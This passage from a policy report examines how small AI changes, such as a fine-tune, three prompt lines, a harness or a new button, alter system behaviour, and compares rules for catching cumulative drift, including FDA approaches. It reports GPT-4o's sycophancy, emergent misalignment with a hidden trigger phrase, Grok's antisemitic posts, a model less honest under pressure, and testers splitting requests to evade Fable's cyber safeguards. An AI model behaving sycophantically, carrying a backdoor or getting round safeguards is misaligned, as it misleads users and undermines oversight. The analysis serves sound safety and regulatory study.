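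CERRE describes a case in which there may be no decision to review. A company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Recruitment staff first ask it to summarise CVs, and some later use it to compare candidates' skills and experience, though they still do the ranking themselves. Under the draft guidelines, pointing a person to relevant information can count as an exempt preparatory task, but making a specific recommendation or evaluation does not, so an employee's use could stop being exempt after one more question. If the developer then gives the assistant tools and lets it plan its own work, it may start contributing to hiring decisions even though nobody at either company chose to use it for that.

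## How much can a small change to an AI system alter what it does?

The EU's one-third rule and most developers' early triggers are based on the assumption that changes requiring more computing power matter more. Since 2025, several changes that took little or no training have had large effects. Some altered the model slightly, some only its instructions, and others the software and permissions around it.

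### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

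OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to post-training, the stages after pre-training in which a developer shapes how a model answers. The developer scores the model's answers using several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct or safe, and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

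OpenAI's changes interacted much as the bowel surgeon's stitches and drain did, but OpenAI tested its changes together before release. The standard test results generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of them. Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

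More testing of the same kind would not have helped. A larger A/B test might even have made the update look better, because people often like being agreed with. The early studies of keyhole cervical surgery also mostly measured the wrong things.

How big OpenAI expected the change to be also affected how much attention the update got. OpenAI checked for catastrophic risks only in "potentially frontier models" and published system cards for "big new launches". It didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Afterwards, it said it had learned that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to announce subtle updates too, explain their known limitations, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It published no measurements of how much more sycophantic the model had become, so outsiders can't compare the effect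 with that of other updates.

### Six thousand examples of bad code

Experiments provide better evidence than a company's account of its own mistake, because researchers can hold the size of a change constant. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, which here meant, for example, that they expressed hostility to humans or recommended something dangerous or illegal. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow task had produced bad behaviour in unrelated ones.

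They also fine-tuned two control versions on the same number of examples.

| Version of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class | Almost 0% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had not asked for | About 20% |

The last two versions learned from the same flawed code. Only the users' requests differed, and in one version they explained why the users wanted flawed code. Knowing how much computing power each fine-tune used, or even how many security flaws its training data contained, would not have let a regulator predict which version would go wrong.

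The 20% figure depends on the questions and the model. The researchers had chosen the eight questions partly because they drew striking answers, and on a broader set fixed in advance the rate was about 6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave misaligned answers to the eight questions only about 5% of the time. The number of different training examples also made a difference. When the researchers used only 500 examples and repeated them until the training was just as long, the model ended up much less misaligned.

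Testers could easily miss the effect. A company that fine-tunes a model to write code will naturally test its code, but Betley and colleagues found the problem by asking about other subjects. In another experiment, they trained a model on examples that contained flawed code only when the user's message included a particular trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't. A tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

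Other researchers have since produced the effect with smaller models and smaller changes. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that they could produce it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned. They found the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, or weights. They also produced it in a larger model by training a very small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. When Betley and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported rates of misaligned answers as high as 50%.

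A small fine-tune can also reverse misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples largely restored its behaviour.

The effect may be partly predictable from the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven, since a fine-tuned model may answer some questions badly and others well. They used activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. If these results hold up, a reviewer would learn more from the original model and the training data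 than from the length of training.

These researchers all used deliberately bad data. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its own polite replies to customers has no particular reason to expect the same result. The experiments show that a small fine-tune can change a model's behaviour widely, but not that most do.

### Three lines of instructions

An operator can also change a system's behaviour without retraining it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

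xAI blamed an update to the software that passes instructions to the model, and stressed that this was independent of the model itself. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and brought back a set of outdated instructions. It was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot.

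xAI said it had then tested the old instructions separately and found three that were mainly responsible. One told Grok to say what it thought without fear of offending people who were politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. The last two could appear in almost any chatbot's instructions. Combined with the first, and applied to an extremist's post, they apparently led Grok to answer in kind.

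This account may be incomplete. Reporters initially pointed to a different line in Grok's published system prompt. xAI had added it a day or so earlier, and it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

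These explanations could all be partly right. Instructions can only bring out what a model's training has made possible, so the same three lines might have done much less harm with another model. This makes it hard to review a prompt just by reading it, and a reviewer would have to run it with the model it was written for. xAI has not published the results of its own tests.

A week later, xAI had to edit the prompt of its next model, Grok 4. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's reasons. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about the earlier episode and gave "MechaHitler" as the answer. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. The surname answer got worse because Grok 4 could search the internet and the material there had changed, so xAI didn't have to change anything for this to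 happen.

The night before OpenAI started withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it had also edited the system prompt as a quick way to reduce the sycophancy. This suggests that a prompt edit can offset at least some of the effect of training, as well as cause problems.

### The same model with a better memory

Deployment settings can change how much a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores models by how few moves they need compared with humans. In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model and determines what it sees and remembers at each step.

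With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table shows four of these levels.

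| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores with the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same games and with the same parameters. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 percentage points with the standard harness, but by only about three with the other. A study using only one harness would therefore have given a misleading idea of how much reasoning effort matters.

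OpenAI had described a similar effect two months earlier in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing old records raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but the foundation's own tests of Astra support the general point.

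ARC Prize still considers the standard harness the fair way to compare models from different companies. The other harness matters more to a customer who wants to know what the product will do, because OpenAI uses those two settings in ChatGPT and in its programming product, Codex. The same problem could arise in a test for dangerous abilities. A tester whose harness discards the model's reasoning might conclude that the model can't carry out a long attack on a computer network, while a customer with a better harness might find that it can.

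A system's permissions can also affect what it does. In 2026, misconfigured internet access allowed AI models undergoing security tests to break into real organisations' computers.

### One model under two names

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, which have identical parameters according to its *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved people and organisations. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for work in biology, and will have them for cybersecurity once Anthropic adds it to its programme for security specialists.

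To guard against cybersecurity misuse, a simple detector monitors Fable's activations during every conversation and flags anything that appears to concern cybersecurity. A separate AI model then helps decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead, so Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

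Without those safeguards, the model is much more dangerous. In one test, Anthropic asked it to turn known flaws in a version of Firefox into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic did not report Fable's results on this test because the safeguards consistently blocked this kind of work.

Anthropic hired outside testers, who spent about 74 hours trying to get attacks out of Fable. They never got a complete attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions they got useful pieces by splitting a task into requests that seemed harmless, and in four of those they completed an attack with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic thinks weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable. The safeguards appear to make a large difference, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells Fable.

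A customer can move from Fable to Mythos through a change in access rights, without any further training of the model. Anthropic can also change how the two products differ by changing what the safeguards block. For example, it decided to let all Fable 5.1 users search source code for security flaws. An evaluator who tested "the model" without specifying the safeguards could report either product's results and be technically correct. To avoid this ambiguity, Anthropic states in each part of the system card which version it tested.

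### A button for editing pictures

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that in late December 2025, X added an "edit image" button that let users alter photographs with Grok. People quickly used it to undress women and children in pictures others had posted. The Independent reports that X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January.

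The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the posts it reviewed, or at least 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images of men, women and children. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

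Only 101 images in that sample appeared to show sexualised children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and classification mistakes would widen it. Even 19,000 images in less than two weeks is a very large number. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the result as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The sample doesn't support a claim that firm, because the group estimated how many images were sexualised and likely to show children, not how many met a legal definition.

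xAI may have altered its image model at the same time, but the visible change was a new button on a platform with a huge audience and plenty of photographs. A model's developer could not have found this risk by testing the model in isolation, because it depended partly on who could use it, on whose pictures, and on how widely the results would spread.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to assess the risks before they introduce a feature that will have a critical impact on their risk profile. The requirement depends on risk, so it applies whether or not anybody has trained a model. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an inquiry into X. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the inquiry covers whether the company assessed Grok's risks properly and whether it sent the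 Commission a special report before adding Grok's functions to X. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* notes that opening the case does not prejudge its outcome.

Vergnolle, who has studied X's three published annual risk reports, writes that none of them mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If she is right, a well-designed trigger failed in the same way as many hospital rules, because it relied on the organisation making the change to recognise that the change was significant. Her full study is not yet published, and X may have sent the Commission documents that the public hasn't seen.

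The inquiry was still open in early December 2026, almost a year after the button appeared. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* lists only one fine against X under the Act, for €120 million in an earlier case.

### Ordinary updates

Most of these cases attracted attention because something went wrong, and the surgical cases have the same bias. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its account of the sycophancy problem, and only the April update was withdrawn so publicly. To find out what a typical update does, researchers need to run the same tests on successive versions, including those that caused no complaints.

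Anthropic's system card contains a short series of this kind. The company sent harmful requests in seven languages to several recent models and measured how often the answers gave any real help. The table shows these failures, both without a system prompt and with the one used on Anthropic's website, claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
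| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the rate of harmful answers rose by about three-quarters without a system prompt but hardly changed with one. A visitor to claude.ai would have noticed no difference. A software company that used the model without a system prompt or safeguards would have got a product somewhat more likely to give harmful answers, although the version number had changed only slightly. Anthropic says it grades these tests strictly, and that many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but still included practical details.

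The prompt affected the rate of harmful answers more than the model version did. Adding it to Fable 5.1 cut harmful answers by a factor of eleven, while the largest difference between any two models in the same column is about threefold. The prompt also slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, with Fable 5.1 refusing 0.34% of them in a companion test, up from none.

An update can also improve one kind of behaviour and worsen another, and a single overall score would hide most of these differences. Mythos 5.1 turned more of the Firefox flaws into working attacks than Mythos 5 had (98.0% compared with 88.4%), but was about as good at finding flaws in other software. It showed less misaligned behaviour overall, but it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often went along with prompts that asked it to state minor falsehoods.

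Older research found larger changes between versions with the same name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, little better than guessing, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Critics pointed out that much of this drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, which a person could delete. But the formatting could break a product that ran the code automatically.

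Some users may get worse results even when an update raises a model's average accuracy. In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple drew attention to "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. It might have corrected 2% of the answers and made none wrong, or corrected 7% and made 5% wrong. The average is the same, but a hospital that had tested the old version on its own questions would have much more reason to test again in the second case.

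These comparisons cover a handful of versions from a few companies, and developers chose many of the tests themselves. They suggest that an ordinary update makes moderate changes in several directions at once. There are too few comparisons to estimate how often an update causes a change as serious as the GPT-4o update did.

### Computing power as a measure of risk

The case for measuring computing power is stronger for abilities than for behaviour. Developers have produced most of the new abilities that worry regulators, such as writing attacks on software, through long training runs. The amount of computing power is also hard for a developer to dispute. The small changes described here mostly added no new abilities. Flattering users or praising Hitler takes no new skill, and the insecure-code fine-tune redirected a model that could already describe harmful acts. Fable's safeguards and Astra's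 harness changed how much of an existing ability people could use.

A threshold based on computing power might therefore be a reasonable way to decide when to look for new abilities, but a poor way to decide whether a model will behave differently for users. These cases also don't test for the opposite error, in which the threshold flags a change that matters little. Some very large fine-tunes may fit that description, but nobody would have reported them as incidents.

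Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose the 6,000 insecure examples averaged 300 words each, for a total of 1.8 million words. For the model trained on 15 trillion words in the earlier example, fine-tuning on them would take about a ten-millionth of the original computing power. The EU's one-third threshold is nearly three million times higher. A threshold low enough to include the insecure code would also include the secure code, which did no harm, and practically every other fine-tune a business might do. It would still miss the three lines in Grok's instructions, which required no training.

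## What rule would catch cumulative change?

To catch gradual change, a reviewer has to compare each new version with a fixed baseline. Regulators of medical software have made more progress on this problem than regulators of general-purpose AI, probably in part because a doctor can often find out later whether the software was right.

### The FDA's test for changed software

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 US authorisations up to June 2026, 96% of them through 510(k), the route on which manufacturers compare a new device with an earlier one. A manufacturer that later changes such a device has to apply again if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use.

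In the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the agency concedes that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. It therefore gives manufacturers narrower questions to answer about any software change, even one they call a patch or a tweak:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, without affecting anything else?
2. Does it only return the software to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
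3. Could it bring a risk of serious harm that the existing safeguards don't deal with, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm?
4. Could it significantly affect the device's clinical functions or performance?

If a change only improves security or restores the old specification, the manufacturer can usually just record its reasons for not applying for new clearance. If the change brings a serious risk or affects clinical performance, the manufacturer probably has to apply. The slides for FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) give the example of a monitor that displays two measures of brain activity, to which the manufacturer adds a third. An error in the new calculation could lead a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the cleared device guards against that, so the manufacturer has to apply.

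The test covers significant improvements as well as new dangers, whereas OpenAI's 2025 framework covered smaller updates only if the increase in capability was "unexpectedly" significant. A manufacturer that has judged that a change could significantly affect safety must still apply, even if the test results are good. Because software faults are systematic and not random, a manufacturer that can't estimate how likely a harm is should judge it by its severity alone.

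The FDA also tells manufacturers how to handle incremental drift. Each time they change a device, they should compare it with the version in their most recently cleared application, however many small changes they have made since. Once the cumulative effect crosses the threshold, they should submit a new application. They should also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, which nobody did with the bowel surgeon's stitches and drain.

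This is the clearest rule against drift from any regulator or hospital discussed so far, but it has gaps. The manufacturer makes the comparison, and the agency may not learn that it decided not to apply for a new clearance unless an inspector requests the records. Each new clearance also moves the baseline, so a device could drift a long way over several clearances even if the manufacturer followed the rule between them. Reports of harm may not reveal the drift. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance because manufacturers don't have to report one.

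### Changes approved in advance

Under this test, a company that retrains its software every few months might have to apply every few months. In 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, calls for three parts:

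- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, it should also state whether software or people will make them, and whether they will be the same at every site. Retraining on new data is a typical entry.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results that a new version must achieve. The 2024 edition of the guidance required the manufacturer to set these criteria in advance.
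- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the planned changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The law, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, contains a safeguard against the kind of chain that led to the ASR XL hip. A company that wants to show that its device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes made under the plan. If the manufacturer got a new clearance for a later version, though, other companies could presumably compare their devices with that one.

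How well a plan limits drift depends on what its protocol compares each update with. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The updated version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, so a series of updates could not push overall accuracy below those targets unnoticed. For subgroups of patients, the protocol required evidence that the new version was not much worse than the prior one. If the manufacturer keeps comparing subgroup results only with those of the previous version, results for one subgroup could get slightly worse with each update while overall accuracy stays on target.

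Few manufacturers use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, found them in 30 of 295 devices cleared in 2025 (10%). The two counts may have included different kinds of device, so they don't establish a decline. Alshahrani found more authorisations in both years, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. If the smaller counts missed no plans, about 12% and 9% of those authorisations would have included one.

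RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who studied devices from 2023 to 2025, called the low use of these plans a "missed opportunity". The loss may be smaller than that suggests, because manufacturers generally lock their software once it is on the market, according to *AEGIS*, and a company that doesn't intend to change its model has nothing to put in a plan. But the low use means there is little experience of how well plans control a long series of updates.

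### Why freezing the software is not enough

Forbidding updates would prevent any drift they cause, but other risks would remain. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) argues that regulators overlook the main risks of medical AI when they focus on choosing between "locked" software and software that adapts freely. One of these risks is covariate shift, in which the patients change, as when a model trained mostly on older adults starts to receive scans of younger ones. Another is concept drift, in which the same measurements come to mean something different, for example because a new treatment has changed which patients recover. The third is that an unstable model can give very different answers to nearly identical cases.

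A locked model can become less accurate without anybody changing it, and a rule that depends on a change will not lead to a review. A freely adapting model can adjust as its patients change, but it can also learn from bad data or get worse for a group too small to affect the average. *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, published by Technology Networks, reproduces a statement in which researchers warn that small, unnoticed parameter updates can lead to large mistakes.

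Babic and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring how a system performs in different and changing settings. This is a persuasive criticism of relying on approval alone, but monitoring finds a problem only after patients have been exposed to it. The regulator still has to decide how much decline is too much and what baseline to measure it against.

### Testing each update against all earlier ones

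The biostatisticians Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon tried to find such a rule in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They were concerned about bio-creep, the gradual loss of effectiveness that can occur when each new version only has to be "not much worse" than the last. They designed policies under which test results alone determine whether a new version replaces the current one.

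They judged software on its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. In their simulations, a new version was acceptable if it was no more than five percentage points worse than the old one on either measure and better on at least one. Under this rule, both measures can still decline over several updates. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After eight updates in this pattern, both would be five points lower.

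Their strictest policy works as follows:

1. The developer submits a finished version. Only data collected afterwards count in the test, so the developer can't have trained the model on them.
2. The version receives a share of an "error budget". In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any stretch of 15 time points could not exceed 0.2. Spread evenly over 15 proposals, that allows each a chance of wrongful approval of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under simpler policies.
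3. As results come in, the developer compares the new version with the oldest approved version, then the next oldest, and so on up to the current one, stopping at the first failure.
4. If the new version passes every comparison before a deadline, it replaces the current one.
5. Its share of the budget becomes available again once the test is far enough in the past.

To pass, a version must be within five points of the best approved version, not just the latest, on both measures, so small losses can't build up. A more lenient policy enlarges the budget whenever a version is shown to be better than an earlier benchmark.

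Feng, Emerson and Simon ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives sensitivity in three of them; specificity was nearly identical.

| Policy | Updates slowly get worse (final version) | Updates improve, then alternately worsen and improve (final version) | Each update offers a large improvement (average over the period) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
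| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing each version only with the last one failed when the updates slowly got worse. Comparing only with the original prevented that, but did badly in the simulation where the software first improved, because a version much worse than the improved software could still beat the original and so was approved. Only comparing with every approved version did well in both situations. This matters outside medicine too, because NICE, the FDA and the EU's rule for high-risk systems each use a single baseline.

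When the updates were good, the strict policy lost some of their benefit. The researchers describe the loss as modest, and the final versions were about equally accurate under every policy that allowed updates. But patients also encounter the earlier versions. In a fourth simulation, where the developer retrained the model on more and more data, average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% under the strict policy and 92.2% when every update was accepted. Nobody knows in advance which of these situations a developer will be in.

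The policies also need a steady supply of patients whose true diagnosis is known. The simulations used between 200 and 650 new cases at most time points. In the simulation where updates slowly got worse, the number started at 200 and rose by ten each time, for a total of about 239,000 cases over 200 time points. A company that analyses common scans might collect that many. But for a blood test that predicts cancer, one of the researchers' examples, it can take 30 months to learn whether a prediction was right.

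All this assumes that the versions keep the same ranking over time. When the researchers let the ranking change, so that a poor version sometimes looked better for a while, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up, addresses this problem of changing data, which Babic and colleagues also raised. Feng, Emerson and Simon also acknowledge that neither the strict policy nor the more generous one can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. As one solution, they suggest that experts carry out a thorough analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

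### What is different about software

Three differences between AI models and surgery affect which rule is practical. A developer can store a model version and test it again years later, but the bowel surgeon can't repeat her original operation on today's patients. An update can reach every user at once, so there may be no small group of early users among whom a problem could be noticed first. And the developer can often reverse an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, although that doesn't undo any harm users have already suffered.

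The most valuable comparison is between the latest version and the last one that somebody evaluated properly. This is fairly easy with AI models because developers can store old versions. A customer who uses a model through an online service may not be able to make the comparison, because the developer can withdraw the old version.

### Seven updates under five rules

Suppose a large technology company licenses another developer's general-purpose model and uses it to answer health questions. It fine-tunes the model seven times, once every two months, each time using 5% of the original training compute. Few companies would do this much training, because each update to a model trained on 15 trillion words would mean training on 750 billion more.

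Before the updates, the model gives dangerous answers to 1% of the questions in a test. Each update adds half a percentage point, so the rate is 4.5% after the seventh. After the fifth update, the model also recommends doses, which it previously refused to do. The company fully evaluated the original version before launch. The table applies five possible rules separately to this sequence.

| Rule for requiring a full evaluation | First update it applies to | What it misses | Cost | Who classifies the change |
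|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update uses over a third of the original compute | None | The whole sequence | Very low | Nobody, once the company has measured its compute |
| All updates together use over a third | Seventh (35%) | The first six updates, and any change to instructions or tools | Very low | Nobody, if the company keeps a running total |
| The update creates or increases a hazard | Fifth, if staff recognise it | The slow rise in dangerous answers | Staff time for every update | The company |
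| Six months have passed | Third | Anything released between evaluations | A full evaluation twice a year, needed or not | Nobody |
| Dangerous answers may have risen by a point or more since the last full evaluation | Second | Any harm that the test doesn't cover | A standing test for every update | Whoever chooses the test and the margin |

Both compute rules rest on the European Commission's one-third criterion for companies that modify somebody else's model. The result depends on whether the seven fine-tunes count as one modification or seven. Adding up their compute is better, but the company would still have released six updates and reached a rate of 4% before the rule applied. If each update had used 4.7% of the original model's training compute instead of 5%, the total would have stayed just under a third and the rule would never have applied. The rule would also treat seven harmless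 updates the same way as these. Its advantage is that it requires no judgment, which makes it a sensible backstop.

Only the hazard rule, which resembles the FDA's questions, covers the doses because they are a new kind of danger. It depends on a staff member noticing this new danger before release. The same person would probably miss the slow rise, because nobody intended it and each step is small.

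A date-based rule is the hardest for a company to argue with. It also covers changes that the other rules can miss, such as rewritten instructions, new tools and different users. But it can be much too slow. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update three days after finishing the release, and a twice-yearly evaluation would most likely not have affected it. A company could also release its riskiest update just after an evaluation and have almost six months before the next one.

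The measured-difference rule applies earliest here, before the second update reaches anybody. It requires the company to show that the rate has risen by less than one percentage point. If the company put about 7,700 questions to the original and to the new version, the first update would have about a four-in-five chance of passing. The second, which brings the rise to exactly one point, would have only about a one-in-forty chance. The company would have to repeat the test for every kind of harm it wanted to cover.

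As in surgery, how hard the drift is to detect depends on which version is the baseline. With the same 80% power and 5% test as in the surgical example, the company would need only about 340 questions per version to detect the whole rise from 1% to 4.5%, but about 25,500 per version to detect the last step, from 4% to 4.5%. If the company had to show only that each version was less than a point worse than the one before, all seven updates could pass.

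The approval-policy simulations suggest two refinements. One is that the company should compare each new version with the best one it has released, as well as with the last one it fully evaluated. Suppose the original model gave dangerous answers 1% of the time, an early update reduced the rate to 0.2%, and a later update raised it to 1.5%. The rate would be only half a percentage point higher than the original's, but users would be getting more than seven times as many dangerous answers as they did the day before the later update.

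The other refinement is a ceiling that stays fixed after each full evaluation. Without one, reviewers might accept a rate of 2% because it is close to 1%, and that version would become the new baseline. The company could then add another percentage point before anyone looked again, which is bio-creep in larger steps. The targets in Fibresolve's plan set a fixed limit of this kind for overall accuracy.

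A company can also miss a problem because it chose the wrong test, as happened with sycophancy. A test of general health questions would not reveal that a model gives a wrong dose if none of the questions involved doses. The measured-difference rule therefore works best together with the hazard rule, so that when staff identify a new danger, they add questions about it to the test. A full evaluation on a fixed date can then catch what both rules missed. Feng, Emerson and Simon proposed a similar arrangement for medical software, with automatic checks on each update and occasional expert review. This combination would cost more than tracking total computing power, but much less than fully evaluating all seven updates. An independent body should choose at least some of the questions and keep them secret, since the company could otherwise train its model to pass.

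Nobody has shown that this combination works for general-purpose models. Their possible harms are far more varied than a wrong diagnosis, and reviewers often disagree about what counts as a harmful answer.

### When a fix cannot wait

Any rule that delays bad updates will also delay good ones, including some that fix dangers users already face. Under the FDA's test, a manufacturer that changes a device to significantly reduce a known risk, or in response to injuries, will probably have to apply for clearance and get it before it can legally distribute the changed version. The median time to clearance for AI devices in 2025 was 142 days, according to Innolitics. That figure covers all clearances, not just repairs, but nearly five months is a long time to leave a dangerous fault in place. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the American surgeons'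 society SAGES, warns that without well-designed change plans, review could create bottlenecks that keep improvements from patients.

When a recent update causes a fault, the developer can often fix it without a new version, by returning immediately to the last fully evaluated one and having the repair reviewed afterwards. Similarly, the FDA's guidance usually doesn't require a manufacturer to apply for a change that only restores the cleared specification. But the developer has to restore the whole system, since previous use doesn't make an old component safe. xAI, for example, blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on an update that brought back outdated instructions.

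Going back to the old version doesn't help if the fault was there from the start, or if that version has a security hole that attackers have just discovered. In such cases a rule could let the developer release a narrow repair at once, if it runs the standing tests the same day and completes the full evaluation within a few weeks. The developer would have to name the danger that the repair addresses, so it couldn't label every update an emergency. Some repairs will still cause new problems, but users would be exposed to them for weeks at most instead of until somebody noticed.

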